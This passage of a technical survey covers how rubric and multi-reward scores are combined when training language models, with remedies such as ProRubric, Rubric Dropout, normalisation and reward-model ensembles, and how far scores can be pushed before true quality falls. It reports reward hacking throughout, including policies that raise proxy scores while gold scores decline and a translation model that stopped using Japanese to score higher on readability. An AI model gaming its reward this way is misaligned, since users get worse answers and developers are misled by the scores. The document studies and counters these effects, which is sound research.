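The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and pays for a group only when all of its criteria hold. If q is 1 for a criterion that the answer complies with and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where the product runs over the criteria in group k and the group's weight is the total of theirs. In the invented rubric, the designers could put the critical criterion in a group with one easy criterion (7 points) and the other three in a second group (6 points). An answer that completes only the first group then beats one that meets only the easy criteria, by 7/13 to 6/13. The choice of groups matters, though. If the critical criterion shares its group with two easy ones, an answer that meets it and one easy criterion completes no group and scores 0,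 while an answer with all four easy criteria scores 4/13.

Under this rule, meeting a criterion raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds. In a group of three where the other two criteria each hold 30% of the time, independently, meeting the third adds only 9% of the group's weight on average, compared with 81% if the others each hold 90% of the time. When the researchers grouped the medical criteria without rewording them, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3 instead of +7.3).

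Grouping does not address harms that no criterion covers. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, the unwarranted test lowered the score by 5.8 points. The table shows the results after training, averaged over three runs per reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
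|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
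| ProRubric plus one appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness lost. Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone does not explain the fall. Tripling the critical weights did not help either, but that was a mild change. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones about 38% of the positive weight, and the rest could still have outweighed them.

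A judge that reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score does as well as ProRubric. The study therefore claims only that the successful rewards avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results, not that a strict all-must-hold rule is best. However, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that an overall score is harder for developers to trace to individual criteria.

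The results also suggest that aggregation is only part of the cause. Adding one criterion to the plain sum, for whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the user, recovers 8.2 points, nearly as much as regrouping. The researchers leave this criterion out of their method because it measures almost the same thing as the physician criteria. That overlap is a good reason not to count the gain as a success of the method, but it also means that the original rubric omitted something the physicians cared about.

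ProRubric still leaves appropriateness well below the untrained model's because it adds the group scores together. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups, weighted 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still score 174 out of 233, or 75%. The emergency group also fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid food and drink, so an answer that urges immediate care but omits this advice gets the same zero for that group as one that calls the situation non-urgent.

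Compensation does more harm in some domains than in others. On a common set of appropriateness criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The study does not establish why writing improved. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where a good answer covers many separate points and missing one is not a serious failure.

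Some criteria only make sense if another one is met. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong drug should not earn points for explaining its dosage clearly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records such dependencies in a graph and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite probably fails. This softer rule did better than both the plain sum and a strict gate, with relative gains of up to 15.5% over the sum. It requires a rubric that specifies which criteria depend on which.

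### Removing criteria at random

Many rubrics contain generic items such as "well-organized". A policy can satisfy this item on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, and a fixed rubric rewards the habit every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random share of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

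Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, so on average it doesn't change how the sum trades one criterion against another. It mainly adds noise, which is greatest when a lead comes from one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead a rival by 6 points, one from a single criterion worth 6 and the other from six criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 3 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 1.2. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why narrow tricks become harder to learn, not as an established mechanism.

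The same noise affects a critical criterion, which is also a single heavy item. In the rubric with one critical and four easy criteria, there are ten ways to drop two of the five. The better answer, which meets the critical criterion and one easy one, wins in six of them. In the other four, the critical criterion is dropped, and the answer that meets only easy criteria wins by so much that it leads by 0.6 points on average across all ten. If the designers exempted the critical criterion from dropout, the better answer would win every draw. Yang and colleagues mention such exemptions but did not test them.

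To measure gaming, they grade the same answers with the training judge, whose score is the proxy, and a stronger *gold* judge. The *proxy-gold gap* is the difference between the two scores, and the *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. For Qwen3-8B trained on the full medical rubric, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

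| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: gold | Gap | Overclaim | Science: gold | Gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changes the best gold score and mostly slows the later decline. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than no dropout, probably because too few remained to represent quality.

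The medical gains are less certain than the science gains, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is Qwen3-4B in medicine with half the criteria dropped. One run reached a late gold score of 26.2, 3.0 above the run without dropout, but a repeat reached only 23.1, which is no gain.

Random removal also works poorly when several criteria in a rubric express the same requirement. If three criteria do, and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues report that this raised the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in their comparisons.

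### The component that varies most

A component's influence on the choice depends on how much it varies across the options as well as on its weight. In the support desk's score, customer rating has a weight of 0.3 and speed has a weight of 0.2. From policy A to policy E, rating drops by 20 points, which lowers the total by 6, while speed rises by 40 points, which raises it by 8. Speed therefore outweighs rating, although the designers meant the opposite.

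In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for training. When GRPO adds up several uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training. Weights only rescale the standard deviations, so a reward with weight 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 has less influence than one with weight 0.2 and a standard deviation of 20.

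In a translation experiment, one reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. When asked to translate a passage into easily readable Japanese, it returned a simplified English version, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A model trained with normalised rewards produced an actual translation, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The English text has the higher plain sum, 1.56 to 1.09, so the training algorithm was optimising the objective it was given.

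The fix is to normalise each reward before adding it to the others, by subtracting its average over the group of answers and dividing by its standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with those of the untrained models. Llama, the model in the example, won only 35.6% of comparisons when trained on the plain sum, but 68.8% when trained on the normalised rewards. Two other models beat their untrained versions even when trained on the plain sum, winning 66.0% and 53.0% of comparisons, but normalising raised these rates to 76.8% and 88.8%.

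Ichihara and colleagues give every normalised reward the same weight. Designers who want some rewards to count for more can apply weights after normalisation, so that each weight more closely reflects how important that reward is to them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, describes a method that does this, called GDPO.

Normalising can also make rankings less accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give a continuous score for their confidence that an answer meets each criterion. The *reward gain* of a criterion is its average score on answers that truly meet it minus its average on answers that do not. With equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10. When Fan and colleagues used correct labels to equalise the gains, the share of answer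 groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset.

They attribute the fall partly to noise. Suppose a judge's scores vary by 4 points for reasons unrelated to whether the answer meets the criterion. Dividing by a gain of 20 reduces this noise to 0.2, but dividing by a gain of 2 reduces it only to 2, which is twice the difference between meeting the criterion and missing it. A small gain can mean that the judge assesses a criterion badly, in which case its small influence was useful. Fan and colleagues' alternative limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, without enlarging small differences. It ranked answers better than the other methods they compared.

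A related idea is to give more influence to criteria that separate the current answers well. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that fixed points encode how much a criterion should count, not how strongly its verdict distinguishes the answers. They estimate a single underlying quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, and report gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard medical and science criteria. Their model assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher quality on one shared scale, which is doubtful for a rubric in which completeness and brevity conflict.

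Yang and colleagues had less success with a different method, POW3R, which raises the weight of the criteria on which the current answers differ most. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the plain sum. They suspect it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

### Dimensions that fall while the total rises

Rubrics often have many criteria for some aspects of quality and few for others. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) examined how this affects training. The study sorted the criteria of a chat rubric into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. The usual rubric score is an average of the five, each weighted by the total weight of its criteria. During training, this overall score kept rising while communication style stagnated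 and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, fell after an early gain.

The dimensions overlap, since an answer that follows instructions well will often communicate well too. To separate them, Xia and colleagues used *Cholesky whitening*, which takes the dimensions in a fixed order, predicts each one from those before it by linear regression and keeps the part that the prediction misses. For two standardised dimensions with a correlation of 0.8, the second becomes

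$$u_2 = \frac{v_2 - 0.8\,v_1}{0.6}$$

An answer that is 1 standard deviation above average on instruction following and 0.5 above average on style gets a whitened style score of (0.5 − 0.8)/0.6 = −0.5. The score is negative because the answer's style, though better than average, is worse than its instruction following would predict.

Whitened scores for communication style and factual reliability both fell during training. This alone is weak evidence of a real decline, because a whitened score can fall while the raw score improves, and whitened scores depend on the order of the dimensions. Xia and colleagues therefore traced the fall in whitened style to particular answers and found lists of irrelevant or redundant content. They then separately scored the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of the weight of communication style. These raw scores fell steadily as the total rose, which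 shows that the model was sacrificing something the rubric asked for.

Their fix, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), compares the answers to each prompt within one dimension at a time. It normalises the dimension scores across those answers and averages them with equal weights, so a dimension with twenty criteria has no automatic advantage over one with two. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores over steps 400 to 600, using the better of two dropout rates for each column.

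| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout | 69.5 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 55.5 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The total rubric reward rose equally fast with and without FRDA, so the better results do not come from slower training. FRDA has almost no advantage over dropout in medicine, where the rubric's weight was already spread most evenly over its dimensions. The nine-point gain on GPQA Diamond calls for some caution because the benchmark has only 198 questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between ProRubric and the weighted sum on the same questions ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 across three training runs.

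Xia and colleagues also tried averaging the dimensions equally without normalising them, and the chat score fell to 64.8, below that of the ordinary weighted sum. They explain that the dimensions with the widest spread dominated the average. For example, a dimension with one criterion that half the answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a dimension that averages ten independent criteria of this kind has a standard deviation of 0.16. In an equal average, the single criterion therefore has about three times as much influence as the other ten combined.

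### Balanced options that no weights select

Suppose a system can choose among three translations whose scores for accuracy and readability are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on readability, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of the first two totals is always 0.5 or more, so no weighting selects the balanced translation. On a graph, the balanced translation lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum never selects an option below such a line. If it scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

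Normalising the scores cannot solve this, because stretching and shifting them is equivalent to choosing different weights. Ranking translations by the lower of their two scores does select the balanced one, which gets 0.45 while each extreme gets 0. The sum is defensible when only averages matter, since a system that alternates between the extremes averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats 0.45. But a reader who receives an accurate, unreadable translation gains nothing from someone else's readable, inaccurate one.

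The fault does not arise in every trade-off. In the content recommender example, the limit on the sum of squares makes the outer edge bulge outwards, so an equally weighted sum of all four attributes is highest at the balanced state of 5 each.

### Minimums, floors and normalisation

The support desk's five policies show how much depends on the rule, even with the same three scores.

| Rule | Policy chosen | Still solved after 30 days (%) |
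|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | E | 41 |
| Weighted sum of normalised scores | E | 41 |
| Minimum | D | 54 |
| Weighted sum, rating of at least 60 | D | 54 |
| Weighted sum, rating of at least 70 | C | 62 |

Taking the minimum prevents compensation, but it ignores every improvement outside the worst component. The result also depends on each component's scale. If the company scored speed out of 50 instead of 100, E would have the highest minimum and win again. When criteria are either met or not met, an answer scores under the minimum only if it meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested something close to this by merging all the criteria in each medical rubric into a single group. Appropriateness matched ProRubric's, but in about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, and such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO.

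A floor protects one component and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, which suits an essential requirement such as an emergency referral. But the right level is hard to choose. A rating floor of 60 still allows D, a floor of 70 selects C, the best policy, and a floor of 73 rules out all five. The company couldn't identify 70 from the three scores alone, so it would need the 30-day figure to find the turning point and set the floor there. A floor also gives no credit for exceeding it, and components without floors can still compensate for one another.

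Normalisation corrects for differences in spread, but a high score on one component can still make up for a low score on another. It fails for the desk because tickets closed and speed rise together, and both reward haste. Even with equal weights, these two components together affect the combined score more than the rating does.

Normalisation also magnifies noise in a component that barely varies. Suppose eight answers all meet a criterion and the judge wrongly fails one of them. That answer's normalised score is 2.6 standard deviations below the average, whereas an answer that fails when half the group fails is only 1 below. One mistaken verdict can therefore lower an answer's score more than a real fault that half the answers share. Developers could have the judge score the same answers twice and leave out any component whose scores vary no more between answers than between the two scorings.

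## Errors in the component scores

Because selection favours options with lucky errors, the winner's score is usually too high, even when the errors cancel out over all the options.

### Why the winner scores too high

Write a score as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where G is an option's true value for the intended goal and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a system scores 100 candidates and takes the highest, the winner's expected score is about 3.55, but its expected true value is only about 1.77. The standard deviation of M is √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 3.55. Because value and error vary equally, each supplies half of the winner's lead. With 10,000 candidates the two figures rise to 5.45 and 2.72. The wider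 search still finds better options, but the score doubles the apparent improvement.

Analysts who advise on investments and other large decisions have the same problem when they estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the problem its name. It occurs even if every estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof, which compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

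When three options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten, the average is 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often. If three options are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) replaced that figure and similar ones. The mistaken figures match the winning estimate minus the best option's true value, so they leave out the loss when the analyst picks a worse option.

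The optimizer's curse affects the forecast more than the choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that an optimizer may choose well and still expect too much. Errors that all options share do not distort the forecast in this way. For example, a judge that adds five points to every answer leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the winner no special advantage.

### Correcting the winner's score

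Smith and Winkler's correction treats each estimate as noisy evidence. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how good such options usually are, combines it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If values and errors are normal, the corrected score is

$$\hat G = \mu_0 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,(M-\mu_0)$$

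where μ₀ is the average value in the prior. In the example the fraction is one half, so a score of 3.55 becomes 1.77.

If all scores are equally noisy, the correction changes the forecast but not the ranking. If some are noisier than others, it can also change which option is chosen. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins labelled with estimates of their contents. One box holds 50 coins, and its estimate is exact. The other nine hold 45 each, but their estimates can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. An analyst who picks the box with the highest estimate gets 45 coins, while one who discounts the noisy estimates enough gets 50.

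*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the correction is guaranteed to remove the overstatement on average only if the prior matches the real distribution of values. In the example, an analyst who thought that true values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 would reduce 3.55 only to 2.84. Analysts can estimate the prior from the scores themselves. If they score every candidate twice, they can estimate the error variance from the disagreement between the scorings, then subtract it from the variance of the scores to get the variance of the true values. This fails if the judge makes the same mistake both times. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its correction reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially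 wrong.

A simpler remedy is to measure the winner again. A second score with an independent error averages 1.77, the winner's expected true value, and this method doesn't require a prior.

### Averaging several scores

Suppose that four judges score every candidate on the same goal, with independent errors. Averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the best of 100 candidates then has an expected true value of about 2.24, compared with 2.51 for error-free scores. If one judge supplies all four scores and repeats the same error, averaging doesn't help, and the expected true value stays at 1.77, as with a single score. Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give 1.97. The company could also choose the winner using three independent scores and check it with the fourth. This lowers the expected true value only from 2.24 to 2.17 and provides an unbiased estimate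 of the winner's true value.

The components of an objective vector usually measure different things. Suppose a goal has four independent and equally important parts, and each of four scores measures one part with an error as large as that part's spread. The errors add up just as the parts do, so the total is no more accurate than the original single score, and the highest-scoring of 100 again has a true value of 1.77. If the company drops one of the four scores, this falls to 1.54. The extra scores help because they cover more of the goal, but they don't cancel each other's errors.

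The support desk's scores fall between these two cases. Tickets closed and customer rating both partly reflect solved problems, so averaging them can cancel some noise. But for a hasty policy, tickets closed and speed are both too high, so averaging them does not cancel the error. Measuring each score a hundred times would not make up for the missing refunds either.

### When very large errors are common

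If errors are normally distributed, about one score in 3.5 million has an error more than five standard deviations above the mean. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if errors this large are much more common. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by the same number, such as eight, no matter how large the error is.

Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its true value, and the errors are otherwise normally distributed, as before.

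| Candidates searched | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Score, with rare fault | True value, with rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.12 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14.6 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 22.1 | 1.06 |

A fault that adds 20 points to about one candidate in a thousand hardly matters in a search of ten. In a search of a thousand, a faulty candidate is present 63% of the time and always wins when present, although its true value is usually ordinary. In a search of 10,000, the winner's true value rises slightly, because about ten candidates have the same 20 extra points and their true values again affect which one wins. Errors that follow a power law have no maximum size, so there is no point at which this recovery could begin.

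As the table illustrates, when value and error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation for an extremely high score is that both are fairly high, because an enormous value or error alone is much rarer than a large value and a large error together. If errors follow a power law and values do not, the most likely explanation is a single enormous error, and the option's value is probably close to average.

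El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind by tracking the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options as that group narrows. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly and the goal keeps improving. The goal plateaus when true values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal distribution. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the plateau is about 0.90.

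With power-law errors, the average true value of the selected options rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to the average of unselected options. The correlation between score and true value among the selected options turns negative because the average excess of a power-law error over a high threshold grows with the threshold. For example, suppose the error's density falls with the fourth power of its size, and only options that score above 10 are selected. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error above 10 to be selected, and its expected score is then 15. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error above only 9, so its expected score is lower, at 14.5.

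If true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on whether the values or the errors have the heavier tail. When the values do, extreme scores come mainly from extremely good options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal might justify selecting the top 14% but no smaller fraction. This rule fits only some of their cases. In the normal example, the correlation is 0.71, so the rule would forbid any selection, yet taking the best of 100 gains 1.77.

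### Benign, weak and strong cases

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens to the goal's expected value as the required score rises towards its upper limit.

| Case | What happens as the required score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Score and goal stay positively correlated among the selected options, and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
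| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and error |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent power-law error |
| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum | Some heavy-tailed errors that depend on the goal |

The 2024 paper uses these names differently, applying "strong" to any negative correlation among the top scores. An evenly spread goal with independent power-law errors is strong in the older terms but weak in the newer ones, because the goal falls back to its average rather than to its minimum.

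If errors are independent of true value, selecting options that reach a required score cannot lower the average true value. This is because, for any given size of error, an option reaches the score only if its true value is high enough. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore at worst eliminate the benefit of searching. Without independence, selection can lower the average true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal's true value is low. The expected true value then falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because in this construction a given large error then requires an even lower true value. Policy E's double closures could have a similar effect, since they inflate the count most where E solves the least.

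Dependence between value and error matters less when the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this case stays benign if true values vary more than errors do. If they don't, a strong enough negative correlation between value and error would make higher scores go with worse options, but this would already be visible among ordinary options, before anyone searched for extremes.

Feedback from users can also create dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions change what its user likes, and scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this influence. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, the version with the highest measured score reached only 986 on the goal, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer this toy model as a reason for concern, not as evidence about real platforms.

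### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five such models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of true human preferences. In some experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

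One study compared three ways to combine the scores from five models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (λ times the variance of the scores). Suppose the models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because one model overrates it. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2, and the higher penalised mean when λ is 0.5, 2.5 to 1.

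When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of reward models improved the final score by up to about 75% with mislabelled data. Using the plain mean of the models' scores still led to a late decline in true preference, while using the minimum or the penalised mean avoided it. Under reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the initial model (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large to prevent the decline, which considerably lowered the final score.

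None of the three rules can catch an error that all five models make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their models differed in pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning seeds. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their models had similar error patterns.

### Judges from different families

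Judges built by different companies would be a good substitute for independent judges if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models share errors, especially models that are individually accurate or that have the same developer or base architecture. Two 2026 studies of judging panels estimate the cost with the *effective number* of judges,

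$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. As more judges join, this number approaches 1/ρ̄. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges carry about as much information as two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labeled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best single member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Better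 ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

The newest models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated across providers as among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent votes don't compensate for a large enough loss of accuracy, and this mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three judges.

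The estimate for accurate judges also depends on the reference labels. Suppose that judges err independently on 5% of pairs and that 3% of the labels are wrong. Judges who are right about a mislabelled pair all count as wrong, which alone produces a measured error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random barely changed the correlation among their open models, but those models were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. A few bad labels matter much more for judges that are wrong on 8% of pairs. Label errors could therefore explain some of the 0.56, and Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment does not identify the cause.

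A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined two "decision models" from separate vendors. The first shared errors with language-model judges on six of seven panels, and the language models also made nearly all of the second's confident errors. The study lists possible causes, including overly literal reading of the rubric and shared training, but its data could not separate them.

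Shared errors also distort statistical tests. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers do not produce 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that counted each pair once did not. An analyst comparing two policies should therefore treat prompts, not votes, as the sample.

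### What finite data reveal about tails

Rubric scores usually have a maximum, so their errors are limited too. The practical question about tails is how many of the highest scores come from error. An analyst can estimate these errors by subtracting a reference measure from the score on a sample of outputs, though the difference also includes the reference's own errors.

A random sample gives little information about rare errors. If one candidate in a thousand triggers a fault, 300 random checks will miss it 74% of the time, while a search of 10,000 will include about ten faulty candidates. When 300 checks find nothing, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 1% of candidates. Fitting a power law does not solve this, because the estimate of its exponent depends on the few largest errors. An estimate based on the ten largest has a standard error of about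 a third of the exponent. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the harm appeared only among roughly the top one in four million options.

An analyst who checks the average and variance of the error can also miss the problem, even by checking good and bad options separately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a goal and a score where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. Only the thickness of the error's tail changes, and it is greatest where true value is lowest. Selecting ever higher scores then makes the expected true value fall without limit.

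Checking the winners of increasingly large searches is more informative. In the normal example, the true gain is half the measured gain whether the system searches 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. With the rare fault, the true gain falls from 46% of the measured gain to 31% and then 7%. A falling share can indicate heavy tails or errors that depend on the goal, and the analyst can detect it without knowing which is the cause. A constant share is reassuring only up to the largest search tested.

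Training weakens even that reassurance, because an error too rare to appear in a sample from the original policy can become common once training rewards it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which real tasks have heavy-tailed errors. Until then, an analyst who assumes normal errors for a new task should treat that assumption as a guess and sample again as the policy changes.

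## How far a score can be pushed before the goal suffers

As a system searches or trains harder, its outputs move away from the ones on which developers first compared the score with the goal. In many experiments, performance on the goal improves at first, levels off and then declines while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. The score alone doesn't show developers where to stop, so every method for finding or avoiding the point of decline needs some information about the goal from another source.

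### The curve in 2022

To plot such a curve, researchers need a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

which averages, over the new policy's answers, how much more probable each answer has become. If a policy now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. For a system that drafts n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, called *best-of-n*, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d in the formulas below is the square root of the divergence.

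The experiments used language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and its score, the gold score, represented the goal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded what happened to the gold score. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

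$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends downwards. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they later searched up to 60,000.

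For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.25 and the proxy score rises as 1.2d. (A straight line is only a rough description of the real proxy scores.)

| Answers drafted | KL divergence | Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
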